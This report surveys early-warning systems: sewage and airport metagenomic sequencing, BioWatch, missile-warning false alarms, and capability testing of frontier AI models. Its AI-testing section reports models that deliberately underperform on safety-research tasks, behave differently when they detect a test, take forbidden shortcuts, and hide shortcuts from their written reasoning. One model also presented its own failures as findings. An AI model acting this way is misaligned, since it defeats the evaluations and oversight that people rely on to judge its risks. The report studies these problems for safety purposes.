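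The costs in the table leave out laboratory work, and a laboratory can't always buy exactly the number of reads it needs. Grimm and colleagues estimated that detection at 1% infected would cost one site $144,000 a year in full with the Bay Area share and $11.8 million with the Ohio share. Detection at 0.01% would cost about $2 million and over $1 billion respectively. Norovirus, which infects the gut, is much easier to find, and detecting it at 1% would cost $52,000 to $141,000 a year. Influenza is difficult to find. The Nucleic Acid Observatory estimated that even with 75 billion reads a week, a virus shed like influenza A would typically infect about 2% of the people monitored before its system flagged it.

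Probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing can cut these costs. With the Bay Area data, the annual cost of detecting the coronavirus with 0.01% of people infected fell from about $2 million to $69,100. But the probes have to match the virus, so this works best for viruses chosen in advance.

#### Waste from aircraft

Aircraft waste contains fewer of the bacteria that grow in sewers. Human viruses typically made up a share of the sequenced genetic material about 13 times larger in samples from Boston's airport than in samples from a nearby treatment plant, according to *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026). If one person in 1,000 had the coronavirus, the sequencing needed to find it would cost about $75 with airport samples, compared with $1,000 with treatment plant samples. The analysis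 covered only four days in December 2023, so the ratio could be quite different elsewhere.

The disadvantage is that far fewer people contribute to the sample. If it contains waste from 5,000 passengers and one traveller in 10,000 is infected, the chance that it includes no infected person is $0.9999^{5000} \approx 61\%$, and in that case more sequencing would not find the virus.

#### The cost of waiting

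An outbreak also keeps growing while the sample is in transit and in the laboratory. If infections double every four days, they grow about 11-fold in two weeks. The 0.42% in the Bay Area example would rise to nearly 5% with a two-week turnaround, compared with 0.7% with a three-day turnaround. Matching that 0.7% with the two-week turnaround would take nearly seven times as much sequencing.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the time from sample to usable result from 14 days to three. SecureBio expects to save most of that time through better transport, automation and data processing, with little new research.

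### What the pilots have found

SecureBio works with CASPER, a network of laboratories that sequences sewage from across the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. According to SecureBio (2026), the network had published 1.3 trillion reads by March 2026, which made up most of the sewage sequencing data in the main public archive.

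The network's best-known detection was a single measles case among more than a million people in Cook County, Illinois. The sample dated from 14 September 2025, but the analysis did not show measles until 3 October, CIDRAP reports. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times, and its fastest warning to a health department took seven days. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted how many measles cases the system missed, so its sensitivity is still unknown. If measles behaves like the coronavirus in the table, a single case in a million should be almost undetectable, so the Cook County detection suggests either unusually heavy shedding or some luck. Analysts can also identify a well-known virus from very few reads, which helps.

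Sequencing can also identify the strain of a virus. At a site downstream from an international airport, CASPER found mumps virus that matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. Somebody had probably received the vaccine shortly before flying in. A PCR test for mumps might have shown only that mumps was present and set off a search for an outbreak.

SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston, because some respiratory viruses are hard to find in sewage. By March it had collected more than 16,000 swabs and found four kinds of common-cold coronavirus and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus in them.

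All of these viruses were already known, so the pilots have not yet shown that the method can find a new one. Even after a new virus's genome has been sequenced, software or a person still has to recognise it as dangerous among billions of harmless fragments. SecureBio's software can look for signs of genetic engineering, such as a fragment that joins pieces of two different genomes. A natural virus with no close known relative would be harder to spot. People used to check every fragment the software flagged, but frontier AI models now handle the clear cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%.

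### BioWatch

The United States has monitored the air for signs of biological attacks since 2003. BioWatch, a Department of Homeland Security programme, draws air through filters in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Staff usually pick up the filters once a day and take them to a laboratory, which runs PCR tests for a short list of agents such as anthrax.

A result comes about 12 to 36 hours after an agent is released, depending mainly on how long the filter stays in the collector. This can still be useful against anthrax, because people usually take several days to fall ill and antibiotics work best before symptoms start. Detection also requires that the cloud passes a collector and that the agent is on the list.

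Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 positive results, none of them linked to an attack. Many were detections of real DNA rather than laboratory errors, because some of the bacteria BioWatch tests for, or their harmless relatives, live in soil and water. During a weekend of anti-war protests in September 2005, for example, filters around the National Mall in Washington collected traces of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, but officials found no related illness.

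By the early 2010s the network had cost about $1 billion. The department wanted to replace it with machines that would test the air on the spot and report within about six hours. It estimated their lifetime cost at $5.8 billion and cancelled the purchase in 2014.

BioWatch was still running in 2026, but official reviews of it have been harsh. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites a 2011 National Academies study on how false positives eroded the trust of state and local officials. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department lacked reliable information on whether the existing system could detect an attack. The department had tested parts of the system but had never set performance requirements for judging the results. This is probably more damaging than the 149 alarms, because a day without an alarm offers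 very little reassurance if nobody knows how large a release BioWatch can detect.

### A national sequencing network

IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to spend up to $100 million a year on metagenomic surveillance. About $80 million of this would go to the CDC:

| Programme | Annual cost | IFP's estimate of what it could detect |
|---|---|---|
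| Nasal swabs at 20 airports | $44 million | A new respiratory virus before it infects 0.015% of air travellers |
| Pooled aircraft waste at six airports | $10 million | A virus before it infects 0.04% of travellers |
| Patients' respiratory samples that test negative for known pathogens | $26 million | Diseases that make people ill quickly |

The government would publish the data within 24 hours so that companies and researchers could build their own detection software, much as forecasters use public weather data. IFP argues that AI could soon help more people design viruses, and that early detection could prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its detection figures come from simulations and have not yet been tested in a running system. The figures are also for detection in travellers, so a virus that started inside the United States could spread much further before the airport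 programmes found it.

The case is strongest for a pathogen that spreads for a long time without distinctive symptoms. One of the Nucleic Acid Observatory's main worries is a virus like HIV that spreads faster, which doctors might not notice for years. The case is weaker for a disease that quickly puts people in hospital. Doctors in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, reported the COVID-19 cluster in a month for which investigators later identified 174 patients. Many more people must have been infected, but probably fewer than 46,000, or about 0.42% of the city. Even with the Bay Area share, sequencing a billion reads of sewage a week would therefore probably have detected the outbreak later than the doctors did.

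#### Cost

Adalja and colleagues cite a programme in Houston that sequences sewage for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, sequencing two samples a week at 1,000 sites would cost $52 million a year. Sequencing the measles study's 11,598 samples would have cost $5.8 million, or about $92,000 for each positive. A health department that mainly wants to find measles will reasonably prefer PCR. This comparison slightly undervalues sequencing, which can also detect other viruses in the same sample, but most of those results would be of no immediate use to the department paying for them.

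The money would also have to come from a shrinking budget. The CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance in fiscal years 2020 to 2025, which paid for about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. It received $155 million for 2026, and the president's request for 2027 is $70 million, less than IFP's proposal alone would cost.

Sweden has a cheaper partial solution. Its public health agency has systematically stored sewage samples since 2023 so that scientists can test them once they know what to look for. Stored samples can't provide the first warning, but testing them can quickly show how long a new virus has been spreading and where.

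#### Privacy

Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample includes sequencing human DNA. Adalja and colleagues also warn that the data could reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a community, and so stigmatise its residents. IFP proposes that laboratories remove human sequences before publishing the data, which deals with the DNA problem but not the stigma. The risk to any individual is small when a sample mixes waste from hundreds of thousands of people. It is greater at a single hospital or prison, where officials may also be keenest to sample because they would know where to look after a positive result.

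#### An unexplained sequence

In 2025 a contractor sequencing American sewage found fragments of the coronavirus's spike protein alongside what looked like synthetic genetic material, and said it could not rule out a malicious origin. Its report, which reached senior health officials just before a holiday weekend, was full of jargon and did not explain how or why the sample had been collected. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was laboratory contamination, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recounts.

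The center argues that officials need to agree on rules for such cases before the technology spreads, including who assesses a signal, who hears about it and who has the authority to act. The right response can depend heavily on where the signal is found. Anthrax DNA in sewage from Uvalde, Texas, is unremarkable because the bacterium lives in the soil there. A detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would most likely be a laboratory error, so the first step would be to repeat the test. An engineered sequence in an H5N1 genome would need expert attention at once.

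## Testing AI models for severe capabilities

With metagenomic data, analysts can go back later and look for a threat they had not thought of. Testers of an AI model have no such record. They rely on capability evaluations, which show only what the model does on the tasks testers give it.

### From a threat to a score

An evaluation begins by describing who might misuse the model, what they want to do, and what stops them now. In biology, testers often imagine somebody with a little training who wants to make a known pathogen but doesn't know how. In cybersecurity, they may imagine a criminal gang with no skilled hackers.

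Testers then write tasks that measure whether the model removes the obstacle. For a cyber test, they can build a copy of a company's network and have software check whether the model got in. Biology is harder to test, because it would be dangerous to have participants make a pathogen. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early test that used written answers instead of laboratory work. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, divided the making of a biological weapon into five stages and wrote one research task for each. The tasks involved different biological agents so that participants would not learn how to carry out a whole attack.

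The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its full ability through prompts, tools and further training. A determined attacker will do this too, so a test that does it poorly underestimates the danger. OpenAI taught its participants how to prompt the model, and gave the experts among them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. It switched off tools such as web browsing for security reasons, but acknowledged that these tools might have made the model noticeably more useful.

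Testers also need to compare a model's score with what people can do using only the internet, because much dangerous information is already online. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Experts then marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

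Finally, testers compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI set its level for concern at an accuracy score of eight out of ten and counted how many people in each group reached it.

### What the 2024 study could detect

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. Participants with the model were no faster and no more inventive. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

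The study was too small to support much reassurance. Each comparison had about 25 people on each side. Suppose that participants' average scores had a standard deviation of two points, which is an assumption. The standard error of the difference would then be

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{25}} \approx 0.57 \text{ points}$$

A true gain of 0.88 points would have reached significance only about one time in three. The gain would have to be about 1.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects and that nobody had worked out how large a gain would be dangerous. The study therefore had a poor detection threshold and no well-founded alarm threshold. OpenAI presented the evaluation as a possible "tripwire" that would prompt further testing, and the study could have supported little more than that. Even a very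 large gain would have been in written knowledge, not in the ability to make anything in a laboratory.

### Higher readings in 2025 and 2026

Models' measured capabilities rose quickly after that. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its "high" level of biological risk, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI said it would not wait for a biological attack to decide which protections were sufficient. By 2026, as mentioned earlier, frontier models surpassed experts at helping with virology protocols.

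OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reviews the company's safety report. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical, its top level, for cybersecurity. It was also the first released model that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

Testers disagreed about how much the model had improved on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra:

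| Tester | Area | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology | Slightly worse on tests for the High level, slightly better on tests for Critical |
| Sequitur Research | Biology | Large improvements |
| SecureBio | Biology | Some improvements, some declines |
| Two outside experts | Biology | Weak at thinking up threats |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | Among the best models |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | No improvement |

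These findings can all be true, since the testers used different tasks. The disagreement matters little for the High rating in biology, which OpenAI had no plans to lower. It matters more for the Critical rating, which OpenAI has begun to prepare for, because a company that had seen only one of the first three results could easily misjudge how close its models were to that level.

Tests of the leading models can also warn of abilities that will soon be available to everyone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the same dangerous ability about half a year after testers find it in a new closed model. This gives a rough value for $T$, at least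 for attackers who cannot get past a company's protections.

### The safety margin

Preparing protections takes time, so testers can set the alarm below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a model's ability doubles every five months, the alarm is set at half the dangerous level, and tests take place every three months. The model passes the alarm level five months before it becomes dangerous. If a test falls on that day, the company has the full five months to prepare. If the last test was just before that day, the company finds out almost three months later and has about two months left.

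Elicitation can use up the whole margin. If testers bring out only half of the model's ability, the measured score reaches the alarm level on the day that the true ability becomes dangerous. The warning then comes up to three months late. In general,

$$\text{lead time} = D \log_2(m e) - w$$

where $D$ is the doubling time, $m$ is the dangerous level divided by the alarm level, $e$ is the fraction of the ability that testers bring out, and $w$ is the wait for the next test.

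| Doubling time | Alarm level | Ability elicited | When the warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Half | All | 2 to 5 months early |
| 5 months | Half | Half | 0 to 3 months late |
| 5 months | A quarter | Half | 2 to 5 months early |
| 2.5 months | Half | All | Between 2.5 months early and half a month late |

A wider margin can make up for weak elicitation, but only if testers know roughly how much capability they are missing. It also causes more false alarms, or at least earlier ones.

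The calculation also needs a scale on which "half the dangerous level" means something. A biology rubric doesn't provide one, because an answer that scores four out of ten is not half as dangerous as one that scores eight. METR's time horizon comes closer. It is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase in 14 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months.

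But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR little with which to set an upper limit. That range spans 3.7 doublings, so a safety margin of one doubling is small by comparison.

### How a set of tests misses a threshold

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests for dangers ranked on a single scale from mild to severe, and gives the tests a sensitivity at each level. A test for a danger beyond the AI model's ability always comes back negative, while a test for a danger within its ability may detect that ability or miss it. The estimate of how dangerous the AI model is comes from the most severe danger detected.

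Suppose that the alarm threshold is at level $y^*$ and the model has already reached level $y$. Nobody notices if every test between those two levels misses. With a constant sensitivity $k$, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{miss}) = e^{-k(y - y^*)}$$

The exponential appears because each small step up the scale adds another independent chance of detection. If sensitivity varies, the exponent becomes the integral of the sensitivity between the two levels. A model two levels past the threshold has a 37% chance of going undetected if $k = 0.5$ and a 2% chance if $k = 2$. Once a model is well up the scale, testers also underestimate the danger by about $1/k$ levels on average.

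Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at level 5 and a model that gains one level per time step. Their results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. The delays in the table are averages over the cases in which testers eventually notice.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
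| Strong at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above | About 40% | 1.27 |

In the last two rows, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as happens if testers stop writing harder tests because no model can pass them yet. This reduces detection far more when tests are weak, because weak tests depend on many later chances to catch the model. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of never noticing that a model has crossed it rises above 80%, even for a company with strong tests at lower levels.

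If testers put all their effort into the most severe dangers, they would have little idea how fast models were approaching the threshold, and would be surprised when one crossed it. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the abilities of current models with tests well beyond them.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how sensitive real tests are, and the model leaves out false alarms. Its most doubtful assumption is that tests miss independently. Poor elicitation weakens every test, so ten tests that share this flaw may be little better than one.

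### Tests that run out of range

A test is no longer useful for tracking progress once models get nearly everything right. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all the puzzles, but the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

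FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, lasted a little longer. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as Latent Space reports. Neither test measures a severe capability, but the same thing has happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. A later model would get the same score whether it was slightly better at cyberattacks or ten times better.

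The gap of nearly 30 points between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups also shows how much elicitation can affect a score. The software vendor MindStudio explains that the adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, and objects to comparing the result with those of older models that did not have this help. That objection is fair when ranking models, but the higher score is the better guide for early warning, because an attacker would also choose the setup that works best.

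Writing harder tests takes time, and many of these tests are unreliable. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced eight reviews of existing benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and that the other four came with too little information to judge.

### High scores and real work

Passing a test does not mean that a model can do the job. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them as it would employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

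Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met its standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The results somewhat understate the models' abilities, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

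METR has found a similar gap in programming. Its *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists reasons why METR's own tasks are easier than real ones: software can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records of how OpenAI's staff use AI show task length growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predict.

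This evidence is strong for office work but applies only partly to severe capabilities. An employer needs acceptable work nearly every time, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that breaks into a system in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Cyberattacks are often easy to repeat, so unreliability gives little protection against them. It gives more protection in biology, where each failed attempt can take weeks of laboratory work and the model can't observe what went wrong.

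### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. None of the sensors described so far faces this problem, because they measure things, such as seismic waves, that do not react to being measured.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how a model can recognize a test from inconsistent tool responses, artificial data, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular reaction. The next generation of models may recognize a setting as fake even if the current one believes it is real.

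Models that can detect a test may still behave worse in it than in real use. In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings during programming work in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

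The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the difference. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings heeded them 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material heeded them only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them, but not for estimating how often they would misbehave. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models.

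An experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work.

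In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so readers cannot correct for them.

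#### Hidden ability

All of these studies measured behaviour. The concern in a capability evaluation is that a model might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate.

OpenAI found something close to it in GPT-6 Astra. The company gave the model matching programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, according to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of strategy, and that the model may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse openly. The motive matters less than the result for an early warning system, because a model that holds back on tasks that look suspicious could also hold back in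 a biological weapons test, which is bound to look suspicious.

thezvi suspects that this is why GPT-6.2 Astra did no better in some biology tests. It is a reasonable guess, but the different results could also come from different tasks, and nobody has shown which explanation is right.

Testers can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and prepared the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that reviewing the reasoning helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. Such reviews work only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

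Google damaged that signal by accident. Its report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those shares are of all shortcuts taken, the total fell by only about 45%, and the number of unmentioned ones rose by about three quarters. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

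### Indicators from inside companies

Companies also have measurements that do not depend on a model's cooperation. One is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before it has learned to act as an assistant. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, the loss over $N$ tokens is

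$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower is better. A perplexity of two means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record in November and proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main values, measured on text that OpenAI had kept out of training:

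| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Not yet known |

OpenAI could not tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects more to appear in the last range, and thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes him as saying that "we may not be testing for them today". Testers could therefore use loss as an early sign that they need new tests, but not to decide which ones to write.

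There might be little warning of severe capabilities. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

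The new rate is based on less than a year of data and may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the research and spare computing power it had accumulated all at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. A one-off catch-up seems at least as likely to explain part of the drop as a lasting change of pace.

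An alarm based on pretraining loss alone would also have missed most of the gains in capability between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Loss barely moved over that period, as thezvi points out, although models became vastly more capable. Most of the gains came from later training and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Mint's *Explained* lists other limitations that OpenAI names. Companies use different texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare, and loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so ever smaller improvements might bring ever larger gains in ability. The comparison problem seems solvable. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's text, divided into tokens the same way, and got a directly comparable loss of 0.819. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief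 science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks that limits based on it would have to make up for its drawbacks.

#### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Evaluators also want to know how much AI is accelerating its own development, since faster progress leaves less time to act on any warning. METR (2026) describes weaknesses in the usual evidence. Benchmarks of AI research often lack a human baseline, and a model may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the best methods. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI are very difficult to run accurately.

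METR proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. AI is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each had up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models started from code that people had already improved dozens of times, which left few easy gains. Newer models may do much better, as thezvi reports a huge jump for GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's own test of a similar task.

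Trends in general ability are another indicator. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures around the time companies began training models to reason at length. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so some of the acceleration may reflect better use of tools and retries.

METR conducted an investigation inside Anthropic in November 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. The estimate is higher when it includes models that Anthropic has kept for internal use, so outsiders who look only at released models can miss part of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted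 some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, including its analysis of what might slow progress.

If the pace doubled, a five-month doubling time would fall to two and a half months. A company with the safety margin described earlier would then have to test more often than every three months, or lower its alarm threshold, to be sure of any warning.

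## Deciding when to sound the alarm

Choosing an alarm threshold means trading misses against false alarms, and the base rate largely determines how bad that trade is. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is true:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, $s$ is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and $f$ is the share of safe periods in which it goes off anyway. Suppose that the danger is present in one period out of 10,000. The sensor detects 99% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe periods. Then

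$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

so only about 1% of alarms are real. In a million periods, the danger is present 100 times and the sensor detects it 99 times. In the other 999,900 periods, it gives 9,999 false alarms.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Few sensors can improve that much, but a second sensor can have the same effect.

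### Two sensors

Suppose the second sensor is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated. If operators sound the alarm only when both sensors go off, a false alarm requires both to be wrong in the same period. That happens in 1% of 1% of safe periods, or 1 in 10,000, and about half of the alarms are then real. But operators also miss about one more danger in every 100, because there is now no alarm if either sensor fails to detect the danger.

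| When operators sound the alarm | Dangers detected, out of 100 | False alarms in a million periods | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor goes off | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Either of two goes off | Nearly 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both of two go off | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Both go off, with a shared fault | 98 | 1,081 | 8% |
| All three of three go off, with a shared fault | 97 | 1,001 | 9% |

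The last two rows show the case where a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared fault, such as an error in the software that processes all the data. The shared fault removes most of the gain, and a third sensor barely helps because the fault sets off all three.

Faults shared across tests also cause warning systems to miss threats. The 20 negative Ebola tests from Rwampara were all run on the same type of machine, so they gave officials little more evidence than a single test would have.

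### Missile warning

American missile warning uses two kinds of sensor that depend on different physical effects. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, and ground-based radars then track the missile itself, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A hot spot that triggers a false satellite detection is unlikely to look like a flying object on radar, so the two sensors' errors should be nearly independent.

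But confirmation takes time. Radars detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. Submarine-launched missiles can also arrive in less than the half hour or so that intercontinental missiles take, and could destroy some of the radars and command posts.

The satellites have to be very sensitive to avoid missing a launch, so they also detect many harmless events. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about such detections or about changes to the sensors. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, only four times. Two of the four concerned real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and two came from computer errors. Nobody had ever called a missile attack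 conference, the final stage, which includes the president.

#### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician who mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

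Officers concluded that the attack was not real when the satellites showed no missiles. This took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, which counts from the moment the test data appeared. Mistaking a simulation for a real attack is an especially dangerous error because simulations are designed to look realistic.

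#### June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, but NORAD, which had supplied the data, reported no launches. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's command post received signs of another submarine attack.

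The cause was a faulty chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see this, because they had no display of what they were sending.

The faulty chip could corrupt satellite and radar warnings at once, because NORAD's messages combined data from both. A separate line to the satellites and one type of radar protected the command posts, because it showed no missiles. The false data also made little sense as an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Officers decided within minutes that the warning was wrong, but an airborne command post in the Pacific still took off.

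Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault reproduced it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of outgoing data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of the repairs and related improvements at more than $16 million.

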